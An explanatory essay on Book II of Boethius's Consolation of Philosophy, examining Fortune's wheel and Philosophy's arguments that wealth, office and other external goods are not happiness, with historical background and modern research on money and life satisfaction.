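# Boethius on the Wheel of Fortune and Why External Goods Are Not Happiness

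## Who was Boethius, and what does Fortune's wheel stand for?

Boethius, a Roman statesman and scholar, wrote *The Consolation of Philosophy* around 524, while he was in prison awaiting execution. It is a Latin dialogue in five books. A prisoner named Boethius complains that he has lost everything, and a woman who personifies Philosophy sets out to show him that happiness never depended on what he lost. She begins her case in Book II with Fortune, the power that gives and removes whatever a person does not control. Fortune turns a wheel on which people rise and fall. The wheel stands for the instability of wealth, rank and reputation, and for the condition that anyone who rises by them must be ready to fall.

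"Happiness" here translates *beatitudo*, the Latin counterpart of the Greek *eudaimonia*. It means the complete good of a human life, not just a pleasant feeling. Philosophy identifies it with the highest good, which leaves nothing further to be desired. External goods are those outside a person's mind and character, such as wealth, office, fame, family and friends. Wiitala's *Boethius' 'Consolation of Philosophy'* summarises the scholar John Magee's reading, in which the *Consolation* as a whole leads its reader away from identifying with external goods and towards something more stable.

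### A career under Theodoric

Boethius was born into the Anicii, a rich and influential Roman family, around 476, when the last Roman emperor in the West lost his throne. He spent most of his life under the Ostrogothic king Theodoric. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anicius Manlius Severinus Boethius* explains that Theodoric held power at Ravenna and let the old families keep up their traditions in Rome. Boethius's father died early, and Symmachus, a senator of great standing, adopted the boy and later became his father-in-law. Boethius learned Greek thoroughly and wrote on arithmetic, music and theology. He planned to translate all of Plato and Aristotle into Latin but got only as far as Aristotle's logic.

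Boethius received public honours as well as pursuing his scholarship. He was sole consul in 510, and Theodoric eventually made him Master of Offices, the head of the civil administration. His best year was 522, when his two sons, still young, became joint consuls and he delivered the speech in praise of the king. H. R. James, who translated the *Consolation* in 1897, reckoned that Boethius was a prisoner at Pavia within about a year.

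The fullest narrative of Boethius's fall is in the Anonymus Valesianus, a short chronicle that modern editors print with Ammianus Marcellinus's *Res Gestae* (1935). An official named Cyprian accused the senator Albinus of sending the eastern emperor Justin a letter hostile to Theodoric's rule. Boethius told Theodoric that the charge was false, and that if Albinus had done it, so had he and the whole senate. Cyprian produced witnesses against both men. Theodoric sentenced Boethius without hearing him, and the executioners tightened a cord round his forehead before beating him to death with a club.

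Boethius gives his own version in I.4 (the fourth prose chapter of Book I). His accusers said he had stopped an informer from producing evidence that the senate had committed treason. They also charged him with sacrilege and produced forged letters in which he hoped for the freedom of Rome. He admits that he wished the senate safe but denies that this was a crime. The two accounts fit together well, but neither is neutral. Boethius was the defendant, and the unknown writer of the other account did not share Theodoric's religion. That writer was certainly a Catholic and probably a Roman, according to the introduction to *The Anonymus Valesianus II Full Translation*, while Theodoric belonged to the rival Arian church.

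Historians also disagree about when Boethius was arrested and executed. Morton (2016), in *Marius of Avenches, the 'Excerpta Valesiana,' and the Death of Boethius*, calls the years "hotly disputed", and her notes cite an earlier scholar's finding that the chronicle survives in fragments, full of gaps and misplaced passages. McMillan (2022), in *Imprisonment and Death of Boethius*, puts the execution in 524, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 526 as its preferred date. If Theodoric gave the order, the execution can hardly have been later than 526, since he died on 30 August that year.

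### The patient and the physician

The *Consolation* alternates prose with verse, a form called prosimetrum. It contains thirty-nine poems, and Magee shows in *Boethius' Philosophiae consolatio* that many of their metres recur in a symmetrical pattern around a hymn in the middle of Book III. Magee also traces the opening scene to Plato's *Crito*, where a beautiful woman appears to Socrates in a dream as he awaits death in prison.

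In Boethius's version, the prisoner is writing sad verses, with the Muses of poetry at his bedside, when Philosophy arrives. She throws the Muses out for feeding a sick man sweet poison. Then, like a doctor, she touches his chest, diagnoses lethargy, wipes his eyes and questions him. He knows that God governs the world but cannot explain how, and grief has dulled his memory of the end towards which all things move. When she asks what a human being is, he answers that it is a rational and mortal animal. This is the standard definition, but Philosophy takes it as a sign of his illness, because he has forgotten what he is. Magee points out that she means he has forgotten his soul is immortal.

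Philosophy decides that Boethius is too upset for strong medicine and will have to start with mild remedies. The arguments at the beginning of Book II should be read with this in mind, because she has already said that she is preparing him for better ones.

The literary form of the *Consolation* is another reason to distinguish Boethius the author from Philosophy the character. The work mixes prose and verse, a form ancient writers often used to ridicule people who claimed to be wise. The scholar Joel Relihan has argued that it is ironic and shows philosophy failing to console. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this too extreme, given the trouble Boethius took over the arguments, but allows that he may have meant to show philosophy's limits. On either view, Boethius may have known that a step in one of Philosophy's speeches was weak.

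### The wheel before Boethius

Writers were describing Fortune as unstable long before the sixth century. *Fortune, Chance and Real Life* (Sententiae Antiquae, 2015) includes a fragment on the subject by Pacuvius, a Roman tragedian of the second century BC. Some philosophers, he writes, say that Fortune stands on a rolling stone and falls wherever chance pushes it. They call her insane because she is cruel and unsteady, blind because she cannot see where she is heading, and brutish because she cannot tell a worthy man from an unworthy one. Others say that there is no Fortune and that accident rules everything. Pacuvius finds this closer to experience, and cites Orestes, who was a king and then a beggar.

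The first surviving use of the Latin phrase "wheel of Fortune" is in a joke by Cicero, according to the conference paper *The Wheel of Fortune*. His speech *In Pisonem* (55 BC, translated by N. H. Watts in 1931) attacks the former consul Piso and also mocks Piso's colleague Gabinius, who danced naked at a feast and whirled in circles without any fear of Fortune's wheel. About a century and a half later, a speaker in a dialogue by the historian Tacitus treats the phrase as a cliché.

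The wheel was older than Boethius, but he added Fortune's defence of herself. In Pacuvius, Fortune rides on a stone that something else pushes, and Cicero mentions the wheel only in passing, as a threat. In the *Consolation*, Fortune turns the wheel herself, calls it a game, states the rules and argues that nobody who has played may complain of them. Boethius also drops Pacuvius's preferred conclusion, that accident rules everything. The prisoner had already told Philosophy in I.6 that no day would ever drive him from his belief that God governs the world, but he is troubled that human affairs seem to be an exception.

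### Fortune states her case

Philosophy begins II.1 by telling the prisoner that he is wrong to think Fortune has changed towards him. Change is her nature, so she was being constant when she left him. He knows her better now, because she has shown him all of her face, part of which she still hides from other people. He has less excuse than most for being surprised, because in his good years he used to criticise her with Philosophy's own maxims. He can accept her as she is or despise her and turn away, but he cannot choose her as a mistress and then dictate when she comes and goes. Philosophy compares him to a sailor, who goes where the wind drives him once he spreads his sails, and to a farmer, who has to set good years against barren ones once he sows.

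Philosophy then tells the prisoner that only a fool would try to hold Fortune's wheel still, for "if it takes to standing still, it ceases to be the wheel of Fortune." In W. V. Cooper's 1902 translation, in Harvard University's *Book II, Prosa 1*, Fortune herself ceases to be Fortune. In both versions, a secure gift of Fortune is a contradiction in terms. That is a good reply to anyone who wants a guarantee from her, but it does not follow that everyone she favours will fall. Some people die rich and honoured, and the prisoner might reasonably have hoped to be one of them.

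In II.2 Philosophy speaks in Fortune's name and asks the prisoner to consider whether the claims are just. Fortune proposes a lawsuit. Let him pick any judge and prove that wealth or rank is the property of a mortal, and she will hand over whatever he claims. Her argument runs like this:

1. The prisoner came from his mother's womb with nothing.
2. Fortune took him up and supplied him from her own store. Wealth and honours are her servants, which arrive and depart with her.
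3. So he has had the use of another's property. He owes thanks for the loan and has no complaint when the lender recalls it.
4. If the things he misses had truly been his, he could never have lost them.
5. He has lost them. They were therefore never his, and Fortune has done him no wrong.

She supports this by comparing Fortune with nature. The sky is allowed to turn from day to night, the year to cover the earth with flowers and then with frost, and the sea to be calm one day and rough the next. She asks why greedy humans should expect only Fortune to be constant, when constancy is foreign to her character. Fortune's game is to bring the high down and raise the low. Anyone may climb onto her wheel, provided that he does not count it an injury when the rules bring him down.

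Fortune also gives examples of kings who fell. Cyrus of Persia once feared his rival Croesus, king of Lydia, but Croesus ended up on a pyre and was saved only by a shower of rain. Perseus, the last king of Macedon, was captured by the Roman general Paullus, who wept for him. Fortune adds that every schoolboy has read in Homer of the two jars at Zeus's threshold, one full of blessings and the other of calamities, and that Boethius has perhaps drawn too freely from the good one. She ends more kindly, saying that because she always changes, he has grounds to hope for something better.

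The weak point in the ownership argument is the fourth step. Owning something ordinarily means having the right to use it, keep others from using it, and give it away or sell it. These rights don't make it impossible to lose. If people never owned anything they could lose, theft would wrong nobody, but a person whose horse is stolen may complain precisely because the horse was his.

Fortune could answer that by "truly yours" she means "impossible for you to lose". Then the fourth step is true only by definition, and the conclusion is merely that the prisoner could lose his wealth and rank, which he already knew. To conclude that he has no right to complain, she needs the ordinary meaning of "truly yours". She also relies on that meaning when she asks whether she alone is forbidden to do as she likes with what is hers.

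The earlier steps in Fortune's argument also have gaps. People are born with nothing and later acquire things through work or as gifts, and a gift, unlike a loan, belongs to the recipient for good. Fortune asserts that hers were loans. A player also has to agree to the rules of a game, and Fortune says she took the prisoner up as a newborn. The claim that he consented fits his political career better, since he entered it as an adult who knew the risks, though he says in I.4 that he took office for Plato's reason, to keep government out of the hands of the wicked. And a man who accepts the risks of a game may still object when other players cheat. Much of the prisoner's grievance is against informers and a senate that condemned him unheard, and Philosophy has already granted, in I.5, that the informers committed crimes. Fortune's speech, if it worked, would clear Fortune but not the informers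 or the senate.

Part of Fortune's argument still holds. Wealth and office depend on events and on other people, and a person who treats them as secure is mistaken about what he has. But he still benefited from the years in which he enjoyed them, whoever owned them. Fortune's odd use of "yours" also raises the question of whether a person has anything that no one can take away, which Philosophy later pursues in earnest.

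### The prisoner's reply

In II.3, Philosophy tells the prisoner that he would have no answer to this speech, then lets him speak. He grants that such arguments are plausible and sweetened with rhetoric and music, but says they please only while he is hearing them, and his grief returns when they stop. Philosophy agrees. She says the arguments only soothe his stubborn illness and are not yet a cure, and that she will apply deeper remedies when the time comes.

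Philosophy has one more mild remedy to try, which is to have Boethius weigh his good fortune against his bad. Eminent men took him in when he was an orphan, and he married into one of the first families of the state. On the day of his sons' consulship, he sat between them in the Circus and handed out gifts to the crowd. Fortune has now looked at him with ill will for the first time, and Philosophy argues that the good still outweighs the bad. If he says that his old happiness does not count because it has passed, then his present misery should not count either, since it is passing too. Death ends whatever fortune has stayed with a man, so she asks what it matters whether he leaves Fortune by dying or Fortune leaves him by running away.

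It matters to the person who has to go on living afterwards. The sum also counts the consulships and the applause toward happiness, though Philosophy will eventually argue that happiness does not consist in them. She says only "if" they have weight. For now she is reasoning from what Boethius believes, to loosen his conviction that he is wretched, and she cannot rely on that concession in her stronger arguments.

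### The wheel after Boethius

Medieval artists put people on the wheel. Brown University's *The Iconography of Fortuna*, which traces the image to Book II of the *Consolation*, describes the usual four figures and their Latin labels: one rises ("I shall reign"), one sits crowned at the top ("I reign"), one falls ("I have reigned") and one lies at the bottom ("I have no kingdom"). Delcorno (2025), in *«Rota Fortune continue volvitur»*, reports that the abbey church of Fécamp in Normandy had a mechanical wheel by the end of the eleventh century. From about 1150, masons built the design into great round church windows, first at Beauvais and later at Basel and Verona. Delcorno also retells a preacher's story about Mastino della Scala, the lord of Verona, who heard the four figures explained, announced that he would stop the wheel with a stout nail while he was at the top, and was murdered the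 next day. Chaucer translated the *Consolation* into English prose around 1380. Dante had read it while grieving for Beatrice, but he portrayed Fortune differently. Danteworlds' *Fortuna* describes the Fortune of Book II as a fickle goddess who enjoys changing people's circumstances on a whim. In the seventh canto of Dante's *Inferno*, Virgil explains that God appointed her as "general ministress and guide" over worldly splendour, to move it from nation to nation and from family to family, and that human wisdom cannot prevent this.

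## Why does Philosophy say that nothing Fortune can take away is happiness?

In II.3 Philosophy asks the prisoner to remember how much Fortune has given him. He replies at the start of II.4 that he cannot deny how fast he rose, but that remembering it hurts, because in bad times "the worst sting of misery is to have been happy."

Philosophy tells Boethius that he is suffering because he mistook what he had for happiness, and that he cannot blame events for this. Walz (2011), in *Stoicism as Anesthesia*, reads her as correcting his use of the word "happiness" for something that is never complete and never lasts. If he never had happiness, he has not lost it, even though he has lost other things.

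But Philosophy has not yet shown that Fortune's gifts fall short of happiness, and Boethius might still grieve if she did. He misses his library and his wife's company, and would miss them whether or not they counted as happiness. Philosophy does not dispute his account of how he feels. A little later she remarks that the people Fortune favours most are the most easily hurt, because they have had no practice in adversity.

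The prisoner could also say that he was happy in a humbler sense. Cohoe notes in *What Does the Happy Life Require?* that Augustine usually kept *beatitudo* for the secure possession of the highest good. *Felicitas* required only enjoying good things, even ones that might not last, as Adam and Eve did before the fall. Boethius does not distinguish the two words. If he had, the prisoner could have agreed that he never had *beatitudo* and still mourned the loss of his *felicitas*.

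Before arguing that nothing Fortune can take away is happiness, Philosophy lists what Boethius still has. His father-in-law Symmachus is safe, his sons take after their father and grandfather, and his wife is alive, though she is wasting away with grief for him. Philosophy admits that her grief lessens his happiness. But she says that what he has left is dearer than life, and she compares it to anchors that still hold. Boethius prays that they will go on holding. He had reason to pray, because Fortune could take these things too. Theodoric had Symmachus killed not long after Boethius.

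The prisoner still complains of how much he has lost, and Philosophy loses patience. Nobody's lot is complete, she tells him. One man is rich but ashamed of his birth, another is noble but poor, and a third is both rich and noble but unmarried. A happily married man has no children and saves his money for a stranger to inherit, while a father weeps over what his son has done. The place the prisoner calls exile is home to the people who live there. She concludes that "nothing is wretched, but thinking makes it so." This is hard to reconcile with what she has just said about his wife. As Walz points out, his wife's suffering is truly bad, and not just because the prisoner thinks it is.

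Philosophy then gives four arguments in quick succession, each with premises and a conclusion. Walz, however, treats this part of II.4 as work on the prisoner's opinions and finds arguments fit for logical analysis only in the next two chapters.

### Self-mastery

Philosophy asks why mortals look outside themselves for a happiness that lies within, and offers to show the prisoner the hinge on which it turns:

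1. Nothing is more precious to you than yourself.
2. If you are master of yourself, you have something you will never want to lose.
3. Fortune cannot take it from you.
4. So you should look for happiness in yourself and not in what Fortune gives.

Self-mastery means governing one's own desires and judgements by reason. Fortune had told the prisoner that nothing he lost was ever really his, and Philosophy now names self-mastery as something that does belong to him.

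Philosophy moves quickly from "yourself" to "mastery of yourself". A man who holds himself precious may be thinking of his life or his body, and Fortune can take both. She means the reasoning self, so she needs Boethius to agree that this is what he is.

It is also doubtful that self-mastery is safe from Fortune. Theodoric could strip Boethius of his office without touching his judgement, but a fever, a head injury or dementia can destroy a person's command of his own mind. A person does not control whether these happen to him, and what he does not control belongs to Fortune.

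Two early heads of the Stoic school, Cleanthes and Chrysippus, had disagreed about a similar case. According to Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum* (1925), an ancient collection of philosophers' lives, Cleanthes thought nobody who had virtue could lose it, because the wise man's grasp of the truth is certain. Chrysippus thought drunkenness or melancholy could destroy it. By melancholy, ancient doctors meant an illness that they blamed on black bile and that could end in madness.

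Philosophy can answer the case of drunkenness because it is usually a man's own doing. In I.2 she told the prisoner that the armour she gave him would have kept him safe if he had not thrown it away, so he gave up his self-command himself. Cohoe finds the same qualification in what he calls Augustine's Security Condition, under which people are truly happy only if they have the highest good in a way that they "cannot lose it unwillingly." A drunkard gives up his judgement more or less willingly, but a man who goes mad does not. If Chrysippus was right about melancholy, then Fortune can take self-mastery away. Cleanthes's reply would protect only a perfectly wise man, and the prisoner is not one.

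Self-mastery is still much safer than a consulship, since no king can take it away. A person without it may also get little good from anything else he has. Self-mastery would then be necessary for happiness but not sufficient, and the word "hinge" suggests only that it is necessary.

In Cicero's *Tusculan Disputations*, a dialogue on whether virtue is enough for a happy life, a listener argues that a man can keep his courage and wisdom on the rack but cannot be happy there. Cicero asks whether happiness waits outside the prison while the virtues go in to face the executioner. The listener is unmoved, and says that Stoic arguments are like certain light wines, more pleasant to taste than to swallow. The prisoner makes much the same complaint about Philosophy's rhetoric in II.3.

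### The highest good

Philosophy's next argument starts from what happiness is:

1. Happiness is the highest good of a creature that lives by reason.
2. Nothing that a person can lose is the highest good, because what he cannot lose is better.
3. A person can lose anything that Fortune gives.
4. So Fortune's gifts are not happiness.

Philosophy's conclusion follows from her premises, but the reason she gives for her second premise is weak. A good that cannot be lost is better than one that can, if the two are otherwise equal, but a large good at some risk may be worth more than a small safe one.

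Suppose one good is worth 10 units of wellbeing a year for as long as a person has it, and that at the end of each year there is a 5 per cent chance of losing it for ever. Another good is worth only 1 unit a year, but nobody can lose it. Over 40 years the secure good yields 40 units. The insecure one yields, on average:

10 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95³⁹) = 10 × (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 174 units

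The owner of the insecure good will probably lose it, with a less than 14 per cent chance of still having it in the fortieth year. On average, he still does more than four times as well as the owner of the secure good. Only about one owner in seven loses it within the first three years and so ends up with fewer than 40 units. The secure good is better on average only if the yearly risk of losing the other rises above about 25 per cent, or if the secure good is worth more than about 4.4 units a year.

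Philosophy might object that happiness cannot be measured in units and added up. Even if that is true, she needs some other reason to think that what a person cannot lose is always better than what can be lost.

Boethius probably knew how far such a premise could be trusted, because he taught the method it comes from. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, late ancient logicians trained speakers to find arguments by running through a list of general maxims. Arguments found this way were usually plausible rather than formally valid, and some of the maxims were at best rules of thumb. Boethius wrote a textbook on the method and a commentary on Cicero's *Topics*, which includes the maxim that things no one can take from us are better than things others can easily take. Aristotle, whose own *Topics* began the tradition, meant such comparisons for things that are already close in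 value.

Philosophy could make a better argument. If a good that a person can lose were made secure, and nothing else about it changed, it would be better. So no good that a person can lose is the best he could wish for. If happiness leaves nothing further to be desired, then a man who still wishes his good fortune were safe is not yet happy. This argument does not compare a small good with a large one, so the example of the 174 units does not apply to it.

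But this argument does not show that a good that cannot be lost exists. We can imagine a mountain a metre higher than Everest, but Everest is still the highest mountain. If human beings can lose everything they have, then either the highest good available to them is one they can lose, or none of them is ever happy. Philosophy believes that there is a secure good, and from III.10 onwards she identifies it with God, but she needs further premises to establish this.

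The argument also does not show that family, friends and health are no part of happiness. At most, it shows that they cannot complete a person's happiness while that person might still lose them. Augustine always insisted that happiness must be secure, but he held each of the two possible views of these goods at different times. Cohoe describes how Augustine, as a new convert, thought that people could be happy in this life, and so left out of happiness everything they might lose against their will, including their health and their friends. Later he decided that full happiness comes only in the next life, and he counted bodily wellbeing and friendship as part of it, since the blessed could enjoy these without fear of loss.

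In II.4 Philosophy does not go as far as the young Augustine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in Book II she gives family and friends considerable value of their own, although they belong to Fortune, and does not claim the prisoner has lost nothing of worth.

### Ignorance, fear and indifference

Philosophy now turns to the state of mind of a man whom Fortune favours:

1. Either he knows that his luck can turn, or he does not.
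2. If he does not know, his happiness depends on ignorance and is a poor thing.
3. If he knows, either he fears the loss or he thinks it would not matter much.
4. If he fears it, he is never free of fear, and so he is not happy.
5. If he thinks it would not matter, the good must be slight, since he could lose it so calmly.
6. So nobody is happy through Fortune's gifts.

Philosophy's point about fear is at least as old as Cicero. He asks how anyone can be happy while dreading poverty, disgrace, blindness or slavery, and concludes that nothing we can lose belongs among the things that complete a happy life. He illustrates this with a merchant who boasted to a Spartan that he had sent ships to every coast. The Spartan answered that a fortune that depended on ropes was not very desirable.

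Augustine presents this argument as a conversation in *On the Happy Life*, his earliest surviving work. His companion Trygetius says that many lucky people have all the fragile and pleasant things they want. Augustine asks whether a man who is afraid can be happy, and whether a man can love what he may lose without being afraid. Trygetius answers no to both. Augustine's mother Monica adds that such things would not satisfy a man even if he were sure of keeping them. Augustine asks about a man who limits his desires and enjoys what he has. In a passage Cohoe quotes, Monica replies that such a man owes his happiness to "the moderation of his mind" and not to his possessions.

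Boethius knew the work of both Cicero and Augustine. He adds a case that neither considers in these passages, the man who has never realised that his luck might turn. Without this case, Trygetius could have answered that his lucky people never think about their luck turning.

Still, happiness depends on ignorance only if knowledge would destroy it. A contented man might accept that his money may not last and go on enjoying it. So the objection to ignorance depends on the claim that anyone who knows this must be afraid. The objection is stronger when the happiness rests on a false belief, as when a rich man delights in friends who will leave him once his money is gone.

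In Green's translation, Philosophy says that the man who knows Fortune is fickle "must live in fear". But people's fears depend on how likely and how close a loss seems, and on whether they are thinking about it. Drivers know that they could die on the road, but few are afraid all day. The prisoner is a counterexample, since he knew in his good years that Fortune was fickle, and nothing in the dialogue suggests that he was frightened then.

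Cicero would answer that even a little fear is too much for happiness. He says that we do not call a man innocent because he has done only slight wrong, and that in the same way only a man with no fear at all is free from it. That is true of "free from fear", but it does not settle whether a happy man must be free from all fear. Cicero also reports the opposite view of his friend Antiochus, that a life can be happy because of what predominates in it, even if it falls short somewhere. Cicero replies that a man who lacks anything is not happy.

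Augustine gives a more modest version of the argument in *On the Morals of the Catholic Church*. He writes that nobody can feel confident about a good that he wants to keep and knows he may lose. This is easier to accept, since a man can lack confidence about the future without dreading it, but it is less clear why lacking confidence should stop him from being happy now.

The claim about calm is the weakest. A person may face a loss calmly because he is brave, has accepted that he will die, or is grateful for what he has had. Philosophy has just told the prisoner that Symmachus is dearer to him than life. If he then bore Symmachus's death calmly, that would not show that Symmachus had meant little to him. Philosophy also told him a few lines earlier that "every lot is happy if borne with equanimity," so she cannot treat equanimity as evidence that a man had nothing worth keeping.

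### The immortal soul

The last argument relies on a belief that Philosophy knows the prisoner holds:

1. The soul does not die with the body.
2. The happiness that Fortune gives ends when the body dies.
3. So if this were happiness, death would plunge the whole human race into misery.
4. But many people have sought happiness through death, and even through pain.
5. So this life does not make people happy by its presence, since its loss does not make them wretched.

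Philosophy says that numerous proofs have convinced the prisoner of the first premise, but she repeats none of them. It is odd that she relies on this premise so soon after I.6, where he seemed to have forgotten it. She may be reminding him of something he knows but has stopped applying to himself. The argument also fits badly with Walz's view that in Book II Philosophy works within the prisoner's own definition of a human being as a mortal animal and nothing more.

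Even if the soul is immortal, it need not be miserable when Fortune's gifts are gone, since it could be neither happy nor wretched. Cohoe notes that the Stoics and the young Augustine recognised no such middle state. Philosophy seems to agree, but she does not argue for this view. The soul might also find a different happiness after death. Fortune's gifts could then be the happiness of an embodied life, just as some pleasures belong to childhood.

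Philosophy does not say who sought happiness through death and pain. In I.3 she had named some of her own martyrs, including Socrates, who drank poison, Zeno, whom his enemies tortured, and Seneca. A Christian reader would also have thought of Christian martyrs. Their example shows that they expected to lose nothing essential by dying, and perhaps that they valued something more than life, but it cannot show that they found happiness after death.

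The final step also does not follow, because something can make a person happy while he has it without making him wretched when it is gone. For example, a man may spend a happy summer by the sea and go home in good spirits.

A reader who thinks that death is the end will reject the argument's first premise, because on his view nobody is left after death to be miserable. He will also have difficulty with what Philosophy said about self-mastery. If the soul dies with the body, death ends a person's command over himself, and Theodoric decided when the prisoner would die.

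## What does she hold against wealth, office and fame?

The four arguments that end II.4 all rely on the fact that people can lose what Fortune gives them. In II.5 Philosophy drops that premise. She tells the prisoner that her reasoning has begun to soothe him, so she can try somewhat stronger remedies. She then asks whether any of Fortune's gifts, even if they lasted for ever, could become truly his or keep their value once he looked at them closely. The earlier arguments had little force against a lucky man who keeps everything until he dies, but the new ones, if they work, show that even he was no better off than the prisoner.

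### Wealth

Philosophy begins with money, which she says looks better when people spend it than when they hoard it, since greed makes them hated and generosity makes them famous. But people can't keep what they give away, so she concludes that money is precious only when its owner parts with it.

Philosophy's complaint that money is useful only when given up applies to any means of exchange, and it is not much of an objection. A ferry ticket is useless until the passenger hands it over, but he is still better off having one. Unspent money also gives its owner choices and protects him if he falls ill. Philosophy praises generosity, which requires having money to give. She also counts fame in generosity's favour, which is awkward because she dismisses fame two chapters later.

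She next compares money with sound. Many people can each hear the whole of a sound at once, but riches shrink when they are shared, and if one man owned all the money in the world, everyone else would be poor. But bread also shrinks when it is shared, and that makes a loaf no worse for the man who eats it. Trade can also leave both parties richer, so one person's gain need not be another's loss. Still, the comparison gives a reason to doubt that great riches could be the happiness everyone wants, since not everyone can be richer than their neighbours.

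Then she turns to beautiful things. The prisoner may admire gems, but "the flashing light is in the jewels, not in the man." Spring flowers do not adorn him, and his fertility does not produce the autumn harvest. If he wears fine clothes, she will admire the cloth or the tailor. If he has many servants, the bad ones are a danger to him, and the honesty of the good ones is their own. He wanted all these things because they were already precious.

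Philosophy is right that a man who takes credit for the brilliance of his diamonds is confused, but he still has the pleasure of looking at them. She could reply that he does not need to own a thing to enjoy looking at it, and she allows that people rightly delight in the sea and the stars. Her argument therefore counts against pride in possessions, but not against enjoying them. It also doesn't show that they are useless, since a coat keeps its wearer warm no matter who deserves the praise for making it.

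Philosophy concedes that the fruits of the earth are there to feed living creatures. She says that nature needs very little, and that a man content with that has no need of Fortune. But people can lack even that little. In I.4 the prisoner recalls that during a food shortage the government ordered a forced sale of food that threatened Campania, a region of southern Italy, with starvation. He fought the order before the king and won. The Campanians needed only enough to eat, and whether they got it depended on the weather and on a decision at court, both of which belong to Fortune.

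Philosophy also appeals to human dignity. She argues that whatever a thing finds its good in is more precious than the thing itself, so people who seek their good in lifeless objects rank themselves below those objects. The argument holds only if "good" means a person's final purpose. A patient finds some good in a medicine without ranking himself below it, but the argument applies better to someone who lives for his possessions.

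Philosophy's last argument against wealth is that nothing good harms its owner, and riches often do. She tells the prisoner, who was rich and now dreads the sword, that a traveller with an empty purse can sing in front of a robber. Seneca, whom she named as a martyr in I.3, discussed a similar argument more than four centuries earlier in Letter 87 to Lucilius, *Some Arguments in Favour of the Simple Life*. Some Stoics thought that riches hurt nobody, because the harm comes from the owner's folly or a neighbour's wickedness, just as a sword does not kill by itself. Seneca prefers the view of Posidonius, an earlier Stoic, that riches cause harm indirectly, by making people proud and arrogant and so driving them to do it.

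Seneca then admits that virtue also exposes people to harm, since many become unpopular because they are wise or just. This is a serious difficulty for Philosophy, who told the prisoner that Socrates and Seneca died because they lived by her principles. By her own test, philosophy would not be good either. If she replies that their enemies touched only their bodies and never really injured them, then the robber does not injure the rich man either, and her argument against riches fails.

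### Whether money leaves people wanting more

Philosophy also says that riches fail to remove need. Those who own the most need the most, because they need more possessions to guard the ones they have. In II.6 she adds that wealth cannot quench insatiable greed.

Lotteries can test this because their prizes are random. As the economist Erik Lindqvist explains in Stockholm University's *Does winning the lottery make you happier?*, comparing winners with non-winners therefore shows the effect of the money itself. Comparing rich people with poor ones would not, because a contented temperament might help someone to earn more. Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini published their lottery comparison in 2020. According to the Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, in 2016 they surveyed 3,334 people who had played either of two Swedish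 lotteries between 1994 and 2011, just over 400 of whom had won at least 1.5 million kronor.

More than ten years later, the big winners were still more satisfied with their lives than the small winners and non-winners, and most had kept a good part of the money. They were much more content with their finances, but no more content with their health, family or friends. They also rated themselves slightly happier, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

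The effect on life satisfaction was real but small. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 0.034 standard deviations for every $100,000. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If the effect grew in proportion to the prize, a million dollars would raise satisfaction by about a third of a standard deviation.

Bohmann and colleagues found a much larger effect from less money. They ran a trial in Germany in which 107 people, chosen at random, received 1,200 euros a month for three years, while 1,580 others did not. All were aged 21 to 40, lived alone when the trial began and had modest incomes. The payments came to 43,200 euros a person and raised general life satisfaction by 0.351 standard deviations, about ten times the lottery effect for $100,000. Most of the improvement in mental health and wellbeing remained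 18 months after the payments stopped.

The recipients did not behave as Philosophy would have predicted. They gave away 7 to 8 per cent of the money, which she would have approved of, but they saved more than a third of it. Asked afterwards what the payments had done for them, 72 per cent mentioned financial security, whereas she ends II.5 by mocking wealth as something that takes security away. The results for satisfaction with income fit her view better. It was up by 0.680 standard deviations in the first six months but by only 0.350 at the end of the three years, as one would expect if people grow used to having more.

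American trials have been less encouraging. In *How Effective Is (More) Money?*, Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues gave 5,243 Americans in poverty either a one-time payment of $2,000 or $500, or nothing. Over the next 15 weeks, they found no evidence that the money improved people's self-reported finances, mood or health. Another trial paid $1,000 a month for three years and ruled out all but a tiny improvement in mental health. Bohmann and colleagues suspect the difference lies in who controlled the money, since recipients in that trial lived in households of three on average and probably shared it. That is plausible, but no trial has yet varied only who controls the money.

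So money sometimes makes people more satisfied, and the claim that it always leaves them wanting more is false. But none of these researchers measured what Boethius means by happiness. Lindqvist suggests that being satisfied with your life means having what you think you can demand of it. Philosophy thinks people demand the wrong things, so in her view a lottery winner who rates his life nine out of ten may be mistaken about how well it is going.

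### Office and power

The prisoner had been a consul and head of the civil administration. In II.6 Philosophy tells him that no eruption of Etna ever did as much damage as power in the hands of the worst men. The Romans abolished their kings because of the kings' pride, and later wanted to abolish the consuls for the same reason. When a good man does hold office, people admire his virtue, so any honour the office has comes from the virtue of the man who holds it.

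She also thinks people in power control very little. The prisoner would laugh if one mouse claimed authority over the others, yet a human body is so weak that a fly's bite can kill it. One person can command only another's body and possessions. When a tyrant tortured a free man to make him name his fellow conspirators, the man bit off his own tongue and threw it in the tyrant's face.

The story shows that some minds can hold out under torture, but tyrants use it because many cannot. Even if power reaches only bodies and possessions, these matter to the people who have them. The prisoner used his power to keep the Campanians fed and to rescue Paulinus, a former consul, from courtiers who already expected to get his wealth.

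Philosophy adds that the powerful can suffer what they inflict. Busiris, a legendary king who killed his guests, was himself killed by a guest, Hercules. The Roman general Regulus put Carthaginian captives in chains and was later chained by the Carthaginians. She asks whether a man has any power if he cannot stop others from doing to him what he does to them. He does have some, though it is neither complete nor secure. She is again arguing from loss here, although she had promised to treat Fortune's gifts as permanent.

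Her other two arguments do not depend on loss:

1. Opposites do not naturally go together. If power had any good in its own nature, it would never come to thoroughly wicked men. It often does, so it has none.
2. Each thing has its own proper effect. Music makes people musical and medicine makes them physicians. But power does not make a man master of himself, wealth does not cure his greed, and high rank only shows up the faults of someone who does not deserve it. So these things do not deserve their names.

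Both have close counterparts in Seneca's letter. The Stoics argued that wealth is not a good, because even the most despicable people, such as pimps and trainers of gladiators, can have it. They also argued that what is good makes people good, and that the gifts of chance do not. Seneca records the replies of the Peripatetics, the followers of Aristotle. They answered the first argument by saying that medicine and piloting a ship are good skills to have, yet low characters can have them. They answered the second by saying that a flute or a harp is good for music but makes nobody a musician.

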